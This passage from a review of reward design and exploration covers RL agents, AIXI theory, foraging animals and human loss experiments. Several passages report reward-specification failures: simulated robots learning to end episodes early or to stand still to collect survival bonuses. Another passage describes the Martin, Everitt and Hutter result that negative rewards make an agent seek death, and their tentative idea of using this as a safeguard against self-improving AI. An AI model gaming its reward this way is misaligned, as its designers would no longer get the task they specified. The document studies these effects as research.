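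A known source of food can also remove the reason to explore. If the agent has already found a full pantry three steps away, going there is worth −5.42 for certain, compared with −9.07 for the unopened door. Hunger then makes the agent leave the hall for the pantry instead of exploring.

### Whether this counts as exploration

*Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2025) defines exploration as choosing actions to gain information about the environment or its rewards, so as to make better decisions. The hungry agent's search for food fits this definition. One objection is that the agent isn't really exploring because it stops as soon as it has met its need, but requiring it to continue seems too strict.

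Agents rewarded for learning also stop exploring when they have nothing left to learn, so if stopping disqualified the hungry agent, it would disqualify most curious agents too.

Rentschler and Roberts also tested whether an agent would learn to explore if it was trained only to maximise task reward. They gave a small language model two kinds of task: choosing repeatedly among three slot machines with unknown odds, and crossing a grid with holes in it to reach a goal. Each slot-machine problem or grid stayed the same for a random number of episodes before a new one replaced it.

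On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is play with full knowledge, the agent scored 0.70 on slot machines whose odds stayed the same for an average of 30 episodes. Two standard exploration methods scored 0.61 and 0.50. When the odds changed after every episode, the agent's score fell to 0.04, within the margin of error of random play. It also did no better than random play when its memory held only 32 tokens. These results fit the arithmetic above, since information has no value to an agent that can't use it later.

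But the agent kept exploring the slot machines even when training ignored all reward after the current episode, so it may not have been working out the value of information. Rentschler and Roberts suspect that its estimates varied enough to make it try different machines, much as if it were sampling from its own uncertainty. The grid gives better evidence that the agent learned to explore for later reward, because counting later episodes raised the score from 0.41 to 0.67. The training data came from random actions, so the agent never had to find the goal itself during training. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) uses the same general approach, training language model agents across many tasks so that they learn when to gather information and when to use it.

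The objection is correct that hunger produces limited knowledge, since the agent stops exploring at the first pantry it finds. That is a good reason to want some agents to explore more, but the search for food is still exploration.

### Adding 1 to every reward

Suppose the designer adds 1 to the reward at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, this raises the value of every endless life by 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Staying hungry is now worth 0, and searching at p = 0.5 is worth about 0.93. The agent's situation hasn't changed, and searching is still better by the same amount. So the agent's total reward can be negative just because of where the designer set zero on the reward scale.

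*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule that adding c to every reward changes every value by c/(1 − γ), so the best action stays the same. Standard methods still performed much worse after such a shift, because they had to learn the large shared part of the values along with the small differences that matter for choice. Subtracting the average reward removed this problem. The direction of the shift can matter too. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) explains that a negative shift acts like optimistic initial values.

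### When the agent can end its life

The sign of the reward does matter if the agent can choose how long it keeps receiving rewards. Suppose the hall also has an exit that immediately ends the agent's life, with a return of 0.

| Course of action | Original rewards | After adding 1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Stay hungry | −10 | 0 |
| Search, with p = 0.5 | −9.07 | 0.93 |
| End its life | 0 | 0 |

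The agent should leave by the exit under the original rewards, but it should search after the shift because only an agent that is still alive gets the extra 1 per step. The flat reward in Breakout works the same way.

Engineers who train simulated robots often face this problem. An episode typically ends when the robot falls over, so if the robot mostly gets penalties for effort, falling over can give it the highest total reward. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) added 0.2 per step to the reward of a two-legged robot to keep it from learning to end its episodes as quickly as possible. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) suggests either a bonus like this or a penalty for ending the episode. Designers still use the bonus, for example in *HuMBLE* (2026), which uses human motion to train robots to move.

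A bonus that is too large causes the opposite problem. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) compared bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step for a simulated walker, and 1 worked best by a wide margin. Without a bonus, the walker had trouble learning to walk, and with a bonus of 5, it collected the bonus and neglected the rest of its reward. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018), the survival bonus led to robots that stood still for a thousand steps.

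The sign of the reward can also make a learning method look better or worse than it is. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) tested agents that learned their rewards from demonstrations. With only positive rewards, the agents kept every episode going until time ran out and never learned the task. With only negative rewards, they did well where finishing the task was the only way to end an episode. Where episodes could also end in other ways, their episodes were shorter but they succeeded less often. *DERAIL* (2020) includes two tests for this bias. In both, an agent can end the episode early or keep going, but the reward at every step is +1 in one test and −1 in the other.

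### Martin, Everitt and Hutter on death

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and that no computer could run exactly. The probabilities AIXI gives to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1, and Martin and colleagues interpret the missing part as the chance that the agent dies. They prove that, for an agent that maximises expected return, dying in this sense is equivalent to entering a state it can never leave, where every reward is 0.

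They then consider an agent that already knows its environment. If rewards are never negative, it won't take an action that leads to certain, immediate death, because some other action is worth more than 0. If all rewards are negative, staying alive is always worth less than 0, so the agent takes a fatal action as soon as one is available. Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore makes the agent seek death instead of avoiding it.

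The proofs assume that rewards are bounded and that the agent always has at least one action whose value isn't 0. They also assume that the reward for being dead stays at 0 when a designer shifts the other rewards. If the designer included death as an explicit state and shifted its reward too, the agent's preferences wouldn't change. In the hall, an extra 1 per step after death would make the exit worth 10, so the agent would still leave through it.

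The hungry agent also shows why it matters that all rewards have the same sign. After the shift, it gets −1 for each step it spends searching, 0 for each step it stays hungry in the hall, and 1 for each step after it finds food. Neither theorem covers rewards of mixed sign, so whether the agent should go on living depends on the odds of finding food.

An agent that has to learn about its environment may also misjudge the danger. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the path it follows shrinks towards zero, even if the path is dangerous. Each risk it survives is evidence of safety, and it can't learn from its own death, the one event that would prove it wrong. It may still believe that other actions would kill it, such as jumping off a cliff it has always avoided.

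Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safeguard. An AI system that preferred to end its own existence might do so once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself towards superintelligence. They acknowledge that such a system would itself be dangerous, and that giving it a safe way to end its existence would be hard.

Hutter has since questioned the interpretation behind these results in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025). Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death. They suggest that it could equally represent ignorance, because some of the agent's hypotheses stop making predictions. A pessimistic agent would then assume the worst about whatever follows. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst future is worth 0 and the agent values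 its options as if it might die. If rewards are negative, the worst future is worth less than 0, so the agent would have reason to avoid what Martin and colleagues' agent seeks. Wyeth and Hutter add that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism. This dispute doesn't affect the hungry agent, because its designer has explicitly made the exit worth 0.

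## How hunger changes exploration in animals and people

The hungry agent in the hall could stay hungry forever without dying, but a small bird in winter has to store enough energy by dusk to survive a night without feeding. Falling slightly short can kill it just as surely as finding nothing. This changes which gambles are worth taking, and since about 1980 biologists have tested whether animals gamble accordingly. Whether hunger also makes animals look for new food is a separate question, though the two are easy to confuse.

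### The energy-budget rule

Suppose a bird needs 4 units of food in reserve at nightfall and has time for one more meal. One feeding place always gives 1 unit. Another is equally likely to give 0 or 3.

If the bird has 2 units in reserve, the sure unit brings it to 3 and it dies. The variable place leaves it with 2 or 5, so it survives half the time. If it has 3 units, the sure unit brings it to 4 and it survives for certain, while at the variable place it would die half the time. With 3 units, it should therefore take the sure unit, even though the variable place gives more food on average.

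The gamble would be worthwhile for the bird with 2 units even if the variable place didn't have a higher average. If that place gave 0 or 2 units, both places would average 1 unit, and the gamble would still save the bird half the time.

Stephens published the general version in 1981, and Houston and Rosenström (2023), in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*, set out its assumptions. A forager has reserves x, needs R by nightfall, and feeds for a time t at an average rate g. If it stays with one option all day, its total intake roughly follows a bell curve with mean gt and standard deviation σ. Its chance of survival is then

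Φ((x + gt − R)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The top of the fraction is the surplus the forager can expect at dusk. If that surplus is negative, a larger σ brings the fraction closer to zero and raises the chance of survival towards 50%. With an expected shortfall of 1 unit, for example, doubling σ from 1 to 2 raises it from 16% to 31%. With an expected surplus of 1 unit, the same change lowers it from 84% to 69%.

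Under the energy-budget rule, a forager choosing between options with the same average energy gain should prefer the more variable one if the average would leave it short of the energy it needs, and the less variable one if the average would be enough.

The rule depends on the reserves a forager can expect at dusk, not on its current hunger. A bird with an empty stomach at noon but plenty of seed around it should avoid risk. Houston and Rosenström therefore object to the common claim that animals should take risks whenever their reserves are low. The rule also assumes that only survival matters. If a little more food would let the animal breed, a moderately variable option can be best, because it gives some chance of breeding without risking starvation. This is one explanation for why rufous hummingbirds in an experiment preferred the middle option of three.

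### Variance and information

The bird in the example already knows the odds, so it learns nothing by gambling, and with night about to fall it couldn't use new information anyway. Its choice is risky, but it isn't exploration. Conversely, a first visit to an unfamiliar bush is informative even if the bush always gives exactly 1 unit, with no variance.

Experimenters can separate information-seeking from a simple liking for uncertain outcomes by teaching the animal the odds before the test, so that it has little left to learn. They can also vary how many choices remain. Information is more valuable to an animal with many choices left, whereas a liking for uncertain outcomes should be just as strong on the last choice as on the first.

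### Caraco's juncos

Caraco (1981), in *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)*, took the first approach. The juncos, small North American songbirds, lived in separate aviaries at 10 °C with ten hours of light a day. Caraco worked out that a bird needed about 765 millet seeds a day to maintain its weight and ate 163 of them in the first 1.5 hours, leaving 602 to find in the remaining 8.5 hours.

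Caraco then withheld food from the birds and controlled how fast they were fed afterward. A bird that went one hour without food and then got 120 seeds an hour could expect about 900 seeds by dark, comfortably more than it needed. A bird that went four hours without food and then got 60 an hour could expect only 270. An intermediate schedule gave a bird roughly what it needed.

In each test, one feeding station always gave the same number of seeds, such as 4. The other gave one of two equally likely numbers with the same average, such as 0 or 8. The bird first made 12 forced visits to each station to learn what each gave. It then chose between them 25 times. Caraco counted 18 or more choices of one station as a preference.

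| Expected food by dark | Preferred the constant station | No clear preference | Preferred the variable station |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than enough | 26 tests | 6 | 2 |
| About enough | 11 | 16 | 3 |
| Too little | 0 | 1 | 19 |

Two of the birds showed this reversal individually, choosing the constant station on a surplus and then the variable one on a shortfall, but the 84 tests came from only four birds.

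The results also support the rule's prediction better than its reasoning. A bird on the poor schedule would have been about 330 seeds short by dark, and even at the most variable station, good luck over the rest of the day would seldom have added more than about 70 seeds. Neither station could have met the bird's needs, so by the rule's reasoning, the bird's choice between them hardly mattered. The juncos may have followed a rule of thumb that works in the wild, where a lucky find can be much larger.

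The experiment provides little evidence about exploration, because the birds had already learned what both stations gave. The one hint of exploration is that they still occasionally visited the station they liked less. During a shortfall, the three birds tested did this in about 8%, 8% and 23% of their choices. Caraco suspected that they were checking whether the food there had changed, but couldn't rule out that they liked a mixture of the two stations.

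### How well the rule has held up

In *Triumphs and trials of the risk paradigm*, Kacelnik and El Mouden (2013) reviewed three decades of such experiments. Changing the animals' energy budgets shifted their preferences as the rule predicted in only 10 of 35 studies. The proportion of failures had grown over time, and the true record is probably worse because journals tend to favour positive results.

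Kacelnik and El Mouden conclude that no one should have expected even the early experiments to support the rule, mostly because the rule assumes that animals know all the probabilities. They would replace that assumption with realistic models of how animals learn.

The order in which animals make their choices supports this criticism. Suppose the bird that needs 4 units has 1 unit in reserve and two meals left, and can again choose between a sure 1 and an even chance of 0 or 3. Two sure meals would leave it with only 3, so it should gamble. A win gives it the 4 units it needs, so it has reason to gamble again only if it loses. Under the rule, a forager should never abandon the variable option because of a loss.

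Real animals often do the reverse. Houston and Rosenström report that rats are very likely to repeat a gamble that has just paid off, and that monkeys and people often stay after a win and switch after a loss. This is a poor strategy when the odds are known, but it is reasonable while an animal is still learning them, since a bad result is some evidence that the option is bad. Many animals in these experiments may still have been learning what the options were worth while the experimenter was measuring their risk preferences.

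### Bees with a familiar smell and a new one

Katz and Naug (2015), in *Energetic state regulates the exploration–exploitation trade-off in honeybees*, tested information-seeking more directly. They started from the "information primacy" hypothesis, which holds that animals are intrinsically motivated to reduce their uncertainty about the world, but that urgent needs can override this motivation. If so, a well-fed animal should explore more than a hungry one.

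Katz and Naug strapped foraging bees into drinking straws and taught them, over six trials, that a certain smell meant sugar. They then fed half the bees, left the rest hungry, and waited three hours. In the test, each bee smelled the familiar odour on one side of its head and a new one on the other. The researchers measured sampling by the bee's head turns between the smells, and its effort to eat by how long it held out its tongue. They counted the direction it finally faced as its choice.

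The fed bees turned their heads more, held out their tongues for less time and chose the new smell more often than the hungry bees did. Untrained bees that were handled and fed the same way showed no such differences, so hunger hadn't simply made the trained bees sluggish.

The result fits the hypothesis, but sugar is also worth less to a full bee, so the full bees had less reason to choose the familiar smell. That alone could make their choices more even, without any greater interest in novelty.

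In a second experiment, the bees had already learned to associate both smells with sugar solution. One smell had come with a strong solution eight times and the other with a weak solution only four times, so the bees had less experience with the second. Both fed and hungry bees preferred the stronger solution. Katz and Naug suggest that information may be worth seeking only when an animal's uncertainty is large enough. But the stronger solution averaged 45% sugar and the weaker one 15%, so the bees would have had to give up a lot of sugar to learn a little more about a poor source.

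A honeybee forages for its colony as well as itself, and the colony's hunger can change how much it explores. Katz (2019), in *Learning and Decision Making Along a Nutritional Gradient*, separated the bee's hunger from the colony's by studying hungry bees in fed colonies and fed bees in hungry ones. Bees that dance to direct others to food adjusted their balance between exploring and eating to the colony's condition more than bees that follow the dances did.

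### Flies among patches of yeast

Corrales-Carvajal, Faisal and Ribeiro (2016), in *Internal states drive nutrient homeostasis by modulating exploration-exploitation trade-off*, fed female fruit flies a diet with plenty of amino acids, with a less adequate supply, or with none. After three days, they put each fly in an arena with nine patches of yeast, which supplies amino acids, and nine of sugar, and filmed it for two hours as it moved freely.

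When well-fed mated flies left a patch of yeast, they next visited a distant patch 75% of the time and a neighbouring one 25% of the time. They almost never went straight back to the same patch. Flies short of amino acids made fewer long trips, moved more often to neighbouring patches and frequently returned to the one they had just left. Within a single session, deprived flies gradually began to travel further again as they ate.

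The flies' hunger was also specific to the nutrient they lacked. Flies deprived of amino acids spent more time on yeast but no more time on sugar. Treating hunger as one number, like the −1 per step in the hall, leaves out which nutrient the animal needs.

Corrales-Carvajal and colleagues point out that staying close lets a hungry fly use food whose quality it knows and avoid the risk of testing unknown patches. But all the yeast patches were equally good, and the researchers placed the food so that flies would keep coming across it. The hungry flies therefore had little reason to explore, like the agent that already knew of a full pantry. The hungry bees also had little reason to explore, because they knew a smell that meant sugar.

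When an animal knows of no food nearby, hunger should instead increase exploration, and it often does. *Neuroendocrine gene expression coupling of interoceptive bacterial food cues to foraging behavior* (2024), a study of roundworms, lists mammals, zebrafish, roundworms and fruit flies among the animals that explore more when deprived of food. Hunger can either increase or decrease exploration in fruit flies, which suggests that its effect depends on whether the animal already knows where to eat.

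Some of this disagreement may come from what researchers measure. Many animal experiments measure exploration by how much ground the animal covers. A starving worm that leaves an empty patch may learn something on the way, but the distance it travels can't alone show whether it values what it learns.

### Exploring with food available

Moreno-Bote and colleagues collect several cases of animals that kept exploring when they had enough food, which suggests that hunger isn't the only reason to explore. Rats preferred exploring a maze to staying in a home cage with free food. Zebrafish kept moving although every place was about equally rewarding and prey was nearby. Monkeys gave up rewards to get information that brought no reward.

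From such cases, Moreno-Bote and colleagues draw the strong conclusion that an animal's lasting objective is to keep acting and exploring. Hunger, in their account, is a temporary drive that serves this objective, since the animal eats so that it can carry on exploring. This reverses Hull's theory, in which exploration serves hunger.

The monkeys are the best evidence that information can be rewarding in itself, since they gave something up for information they couldn't use. The rats are weaker evidence that exploration takes priority over hunger, because they could eat freely before entering the maze. To show that exploration comes first, an experiment would have to make a hungry animal choose between exploring and eating.

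Katz and Naug also describe contrafreeloading, in which animals work for food although identical food is freely available. According to information primacy, animals do this to keep track of other food sources in case the free one runs out. If so, the behaviour is useful in the long run even though it brings no immediate benefit. This also suggests a compromise between the views of Hull and of Moreno-Bote and colleagues, in which curiosity prepares a well-fed animal for hunger and gives way once the animal is hungry.

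### People who are losing

Experimenters can take points or money away from people more easily than food. Doing so also tests whether negative outcomes change exploration when they shouldn't. A game with losses of 40 or 60 points is the same as one with wins of 60 or 40 points, with 100 subtracted from each outcome, so a rational player would explore equally in both.

Lejarraga and Hertwig (2016), in *How the threat of losses makes people explore more than the promise of gains*, analysed the choices of 198 people. Each person faced 12 problems, some with only gains, some with only losses and some with both. In each problem, they chose 100 times between a safe option and a risky one, and saw what they had won or lost after every choice.

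Lejarraga and Hertwig measured exploration by how often people switched between two options. 63% of people switched more in the loss problems than in the gain problems, and 35% switched less. The difference on any one trial was small. It was largest early on and reversed after about 60 choices. In earlier experiments where people could sample the options for free before making one choice that counted, they also sampled about 25% more when facing losses.

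Switching is a crude measure of exploration, though, because someone who leaves an option after every bad result will switch often when all the results are losses, even if they aren't trying to learn anything.

Krueger, Wilson and Cohen (2017), in *Strategies for exploration in the domain of losses*, separated the two by varying how many choices remained. Their volunteers played short games with two slot machines, which added points in one half of the experiment and subtracted them in the other. The first four plays of each game were fixed, and in half the games three were on one machine and one was on the other. The player then had either one free choice or six.

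When people have only one choice left, what they learn can't improve a later choice, so picking the less familiar machine shows only a liking for uncertainty. When they have six left, trying that machine could improve the next five choices. The increase in how often they pick it with six choices left rather than one therefore measures how much they seek information.

That increase was the same for gains and losses, but people facing losses picked the less familiar machine more often overall, whether they had one choice left or six. Krueger and colleagues explain this by people's expectations of a machine they hardly know, which seemed to be optimistic when they faced losses and pessimistic when they faced gains. The final analysis included only 34 people, but the study is the clearest evidence here that losing can make people try the unknown without making them value information more.

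Random choices may also contribute. Reitich-Stolero and colleagues (2025), in *Rate and noise in human amygdala drive increased exploration in aversive learning*, recorded single neurons while people played a learning game with gains and losses. In both gain and loss trials, neurons in the amygdala and temporal cortex changed their activity before people explored. But people explored more when trying to avoid losses, and noisier activity in the amygdala contributed to this. Krueger and colleagues had found no more randomness under losses than under gains, so the findings conflict on the source of the extra exploration.

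Exploring more in response to losses doesn't seem to help people. Danwitz, in *Exploration in Domains with Gains or Losses* (2025), ran two online experiments in which people could only win or only lose. They explored more when they could only lose, and did worse. The Weizmann Institute's account of the amygdala study likewise describes people who kept trying alternatives even when this left them worse off in the short term. The hungry agent could end its penalty by finding food, but these players faced losses whichever option they chose, so they had no more to gain from exploring than people who were winning.

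## What reward serves a limited learner best

The designer of an artificial agent can choose what the agent finds rewarding. If the goal is for the agent to eat as many meals as possible, rewarding only meals may not work best. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning: An Evolutionary Perspective*, found that an agent can eat far more if it is also rewarded for other things, such as opening boxes or taking an action it hasn't taken lately.

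### The designer's goal and the agent's reward

Singh and colleagues separate two things that engineers usually treat as one. Fitness is the designer's score for the agent's whole life, such as the number of meals it ate. Reward is what the agent learns from, step by step. The optimal reward is the one that leads to the most fitness:

r* = arg max E[F(h)]

To test a candidate reward function r, the designer gives it to an agent in a world drawn at random from those the agent might face. The agent lives and learns there, producing a life history h with fitness F(h), which the agent never needs to know. E[F(h)] is the average fitness over many such lives, and r* is the candidate with the highest average.

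The candidate reward functions include those based only on fitness, so the best candidate can't do worse than those. It can do better if the agent has limits. Suppose an agent can plan only two steps ahead and the nearest pantry is four steps away. If only food earns reward, every action looks worthless and the agent wanders at random. A small reward for entering rooms it hasn't visited lately would take it from room to room until food came within range. The agent would eat more, even though the designer doesn't care about rooms. Such a reward can also help an agent with a short life, which may die before it learns the way from food rewards alone.

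An agent without such limits would probably gain nothing from a different reward, as *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) conjectures. Singh and colleagues quote a similar argument about human preferences by Samuelson and Swinkels, in which someone who fully understood how the world works would leave the most descendants by caring only about having descendants, but without that understanding it helps to care about eating and sex as well.

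### Two boxes of food

In the first experiment, the agent lived on a grid of 36 squares, divided into four rooms by barriers with gaps. Two of the four corners held a box. A closed box contained food, but the food escaped one step after the agent opened the box, so the agent had to eat immediately. An open box closed again with probability 0.1 at each step. The agent was full for one step after a meal and hungry the rest of the time, and each meal added 1 to its fitness.

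The boxes stayed in place throughout a life but moved between lives. A reward function could therefore signal that boxes mattered, but the agent had to learn where they were. It used Q-learning, with a separate value estimate for every action in every state.

Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions, each of which set a reward for every combination of hunger and box positions. In one condition, food was available throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half. The winning values were:

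| Food available | Reward function | Just ate | Hungry, a box just opened | Hungry otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole life | Best overall | 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.2 or 0.1 | −0.01 to −0.05 |
| Whole life | Best based on food alone | 0.7 | −0.005 | −0.005 |
| Second half | Best overall | 0.5 or 0.3 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Second half | Best based on food alone | 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

Where the table gives two values, the higher one applies when the other box is open.

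Both of the best overall rewards favoured opening boxes. In the second condition, opening a box only reduced the penalty for hunger from −0.05 to −0.01, but that was enough to make the agent play with empty boxes for 10,000 steps. When food appeared, the agent already knew how to reach and open the boxes.

The best overall reward also led to a better way of feeding. An open box closes after ten steps on average, and walking to the other box usually takes fewer, so an agent can eat more by going back and forth. Agents with the best overall reward did this, while agents rewarded for food alone mostly waited beside one box. Agents with some other reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time but often didn't stop to eat.

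Singh and colleagues chose the closing probability to make running between the boxes worthwhile, so the experiment shows what can happen but not how often. Because they kept the highest of 54,000 estimated scores, the exact winning values may partly reflect luck.

### Why slightly negative hunger leads to exploration

Even the best reward functions based on food alone gave a slightly negative reward for hunger. The definition of fitness did not require this, since a reward of 0 for hunger would also have favoured eating. Singh and colleagues attribute the benefit of the negative reward to optimistic initial values, which are starting estimates higher than the rewards that actions bring. Such estimates lead a learner to try every action.

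Suppose all Q-values start at 0, the discount factor is 0.99, as in the experiment, and each update moves an estimate a tenth of the way towards its new target. The agent tries an action, finds no food and gets −0.01. Its new estimate for that action is

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−0.01 + 0.99 × 0) = −0.001

The estimates for the other actions are still 0, so an untried action now looks better. Once the agent has tried every action in a square, its best estimate there is −0.001. The first time it makes a move into that square, its estimate for the move falls to about −0.0011. If the square still had an untried action, the estimate would fall only to −0.001. The agent therefore tends to move toward squares with untried actions.

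An initial estimate of zero is optimistic here because endless hunger at −0.01 per step is worth −0.01/(1 − 0.99) = −1. The agent in the hall searched because it had compared the expected returns of searching and staying. This agent calculates nothing about information and only finds that each action it tries is slightly worse than it estimated.

If hunger earned 0 instead, small random differences in the starting estimates could keep the agent repeating a useless action. In the experiment, these estimates were random numbers between −0.001 and 0.001. Suppose the estimate for walking into a wall starts at 0.001 and the next best action's at 0.0009. With no penalty for hunger, each attempt lowers the wall estimate by only 0.1%, so the agent walks into the wall 106 times before it prefers another action, unless a random action moves it away. With a penalty of 0.01, it prefers another action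 after one attempt.

The effect also fades when the agent eats regularly. If the reward is 0.5 for a meal and −0.01 for each hungry step, an agent that eats more than once every 51 steps earns a positive reward on average. Its estimates for the actions that lead to food rise above 0, so untried actions no longer look better. This may be why agents rewarded for food alone settled beside one box.

An agent has to visit a new state before it can earn a curiosity bonus. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* points out that optimistic values, by contrast, make an action look better before the agent has tried it. The paper also reports that a curiosity bonus can make exploration worse. When a Q-learning agent with a neural network earned a bonus from random network distillation, the bonus was high everywhere at first, so it acted like a positive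 shift in reward and made untried actions look worse. Subtracting a constant to keep the bonus at or below zero solved the problem.

### When optimism doesn't work

A penalty for hunger encourages exploration only if the starting estimates are too high. If they start at −2 in the same example, one try raises an estimate to −1.999, because even endless hunger is worth only −1. The agent then repeats the action it just tried, because that action now has the highest estimate.

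The effect may also disappear if the agent's estimates generalise from one state to another. With a table of Q-values, trying an action lowers only one entry, but a neural network may also lower its estimates for similar actions that the agent has never tried. Shifting rewards downwards has still helped agents with neural networks explore, and *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) notes that it saves the designer from setting the network's parameters to produce high starting values. But there is no theory of how large the shift should be.

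Finally, the agent loses its optimism as it learns, though in the boxes world this would take a long time. Thirty-six squares and six actions give at least 216 estimates, so in 10,000 steps the agent can try each about 46 times. With the numbers above, that would lower the estimates to only about −0.045, and most of the optimism would remain when the food appeared. But after hundreds of thousands of steps without food, every estimate would be close to −1. If food then appeared somewhere new, the agent would have no reason to look for it and could find it only through random actions.

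### Worms in three corridors

In Singh and colleagues' second experiment, a bird had to keep exploring throughout its life. It lived for 10,000 steps on a grid of nine squares that formed three dead-end corridors. A worm sat at the end of one corridor, and the bird could see it only when it was on the same square. When the bird ate the worm, another appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors.

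The bird planned well but had a poor memory. It counted how often each action had led to each result and used the counts to plan as far ahead as necessary. But its model included only its position, its hunger and whether it was on the same square as a worm, so it couldn't represent that it had just found a corridor empty.

The reward function had two parts:

reward = 0.147 × (1 if the bird has just eaten) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

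Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. The novelty term in brackets is 0 for an action it took one step ago, 0.9 for one it took ten steps ago and 0.99 for one it took a hundred steps ago. Unlike a reward based on visit counts, this term recovers while the bird goes without repeating the action in that state. The weights shown are the best the search found.

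| Reward | Average number of worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Food alone | 1.09 |
| None, so the bird acts at random | 60.5 |
| Food and novelty, with the best weights | 408.7 |

Rewarding food alone did so badly because the bird kept returning to the place where it had last eaten. Until it found a worm, all its plans were worth the same, so it moved at random. After its first meal, its model contained one successful visit to the end of one corridor and nothing as promising elsewhere. It went back, but the next worm was always in another corridor, and none could appear in the first until the bird had eaten one somewhere else. Each failed visit lowered its estimate of the chance of finding food there, from certainty to a half, a third and so on, but never to zero. In its model, untried actions left it where it was, so going back remained the best plan it knew.

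The reward for novelty broke this loop by making the bird check the corridors it had neglected longest. But without any reward for food, the bird would treat eating as another action to try occasionally, even with a worm in front of it. A small weight on the food reward prevents this. The novelty rewards for actions last taken ten and a hundred steps ago differ by only about 0.09 after weighting, so an extra 0.147 for eating usually makes the bird eat.

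### Matching the reward to the limitation

If a special reward compensates for an agent's limits, it should become unnecessary when the limits disappear. Sorg and colleagues tested this in the same corridors with a bird that could always see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. With no planning, the bird acted at random whatever its reward was. With eight steps or more, which was as far as it ever needed to look, food alone was already the best reward. In between, adding a reward for novelty helped, sometimes as much as planning two steps further.

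They also ran the version with the hidden worm for 200,000 steps and compared the forgetful bird with one that could remember which corridors it had checked. With food and novelty rewards, the forgetful bird ate 0.0745 worms per step, about 65% of the 0.1153 eaten by the bird with memory. The novelty reward therefore made up for much, but not all, of the missing memory.

Another limitation called for almost the opposite of curiosity. In this world, the shortest route to the food passed through a dark room covering two squares that the agent couldn't tell apart. With food as its only reward, the agent kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, although its model predicted that it would come out on the other. The best reward function heavily penalised places where the model made errors, with a weight of −0.963, and gave a small reward for rarely tried actions so that the agent would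 build a model. A reward for prediction error would have drawn the agent into the dark room. With the best reward function, it learned to walk around the room and ate 0.0895 worms per step, compared with 0.0138 when food was its only reward.

The same weights worked nearly as well in a second world, where a fan blew the agent back and its model again failed in one spot. This suggests a reward can carry over to a new world if the agent's weakness stays the same. It also means there may be no single best curiosity signal, since a signal that helps a forgetful agent could harm one with a faulty model.

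### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Engineers have a safer way to add rewards, which they call potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

When the agent leaves a state, it loses whatever shaping reward it gained by entering. Over an endless life, everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, Φ(s₀), so shaping changes every return by −Φ(s₀). *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proves that shaping is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of all courses of action, not only the best one, if and only if they share the same distribution of starting states.

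In the hall with two doors, the true values are 3.6 for the hall and 4 for the passage. If the designer uses these as potentials, the right door immediately gives 0 + 0.9 × 4 − 3.6 = 0, and the left door gives 1 − 3.6 = −2.6. The agent no longer has to reach the pantry to learn which door is better.

In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003), Wiewiora proved that shaping has the same effect on a Q-learning agent as adding the potentials to its starting Q-values. The penalty for hunger is a simple case. If every state has a potential of 1 and γ is 0.99, shaping adds 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 to every reward, which has the same effect as starting every Q-value 1 higher.

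Optimistic starting estimates don't always help when shaping is this informative. If all estimates in the shaped hall start at 0, the estimate for the right door is still 0 after the agent tries it, the same as for the untried left door. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore recommends starting the estimates slightly below 0. The right door then has the higher estimate after a single try, so the agent needn't try the left one.

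Singh and colleagues argue that shaping can't do what their best rewards do. Its influence fades as the agent learns, so shaping that encouraged an agent to play with boxes might wear off before food appeared. The problem is worse in the corridors, where the best plan for getting food under the bird's faulty model is to keep revisiting an empty corridor. Shaping wouldn't change which plan is best, so the bird needs a reward that permanently changes what it tries to do.

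This makes optimal rewards riskier than shaping. Shaping with badly chosen potentials can slow an agent down, but it doesn't change which policy is best. A badly chosen permanent reward can lead the agent to spend its life opening boxes instead of eating.

### A difference of degree

Singh and colleagues think their results support the continuum between intrinsic and extrinsic reward described earlier. Barto, Singh and Lewis take the same view in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*. The same search selected rewards for eating and for opening boxes because both increased fitness.

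This account of where the rewards come from is convincing, but the distinction is still useful to a designer. The novelty term in the corridors doesn't involve worms and could apply in almost any world. The reward for opening boxes works only in a world with boxes, and it is more like a hint about how to do the task than like curiosity. Both kinds can raise fitness, but only the novelty term would help an agent whose designer doesn't yet know what the task will be.

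Sutton and Barto advise designers in their textbook to use rewards to specify what the agent should achieve, not to give hints like this about how to achieve it. Singh and colleagues agree that this is good advice for anyone writing a reward function by hand, and they found helpful exceptions only through extensive search.

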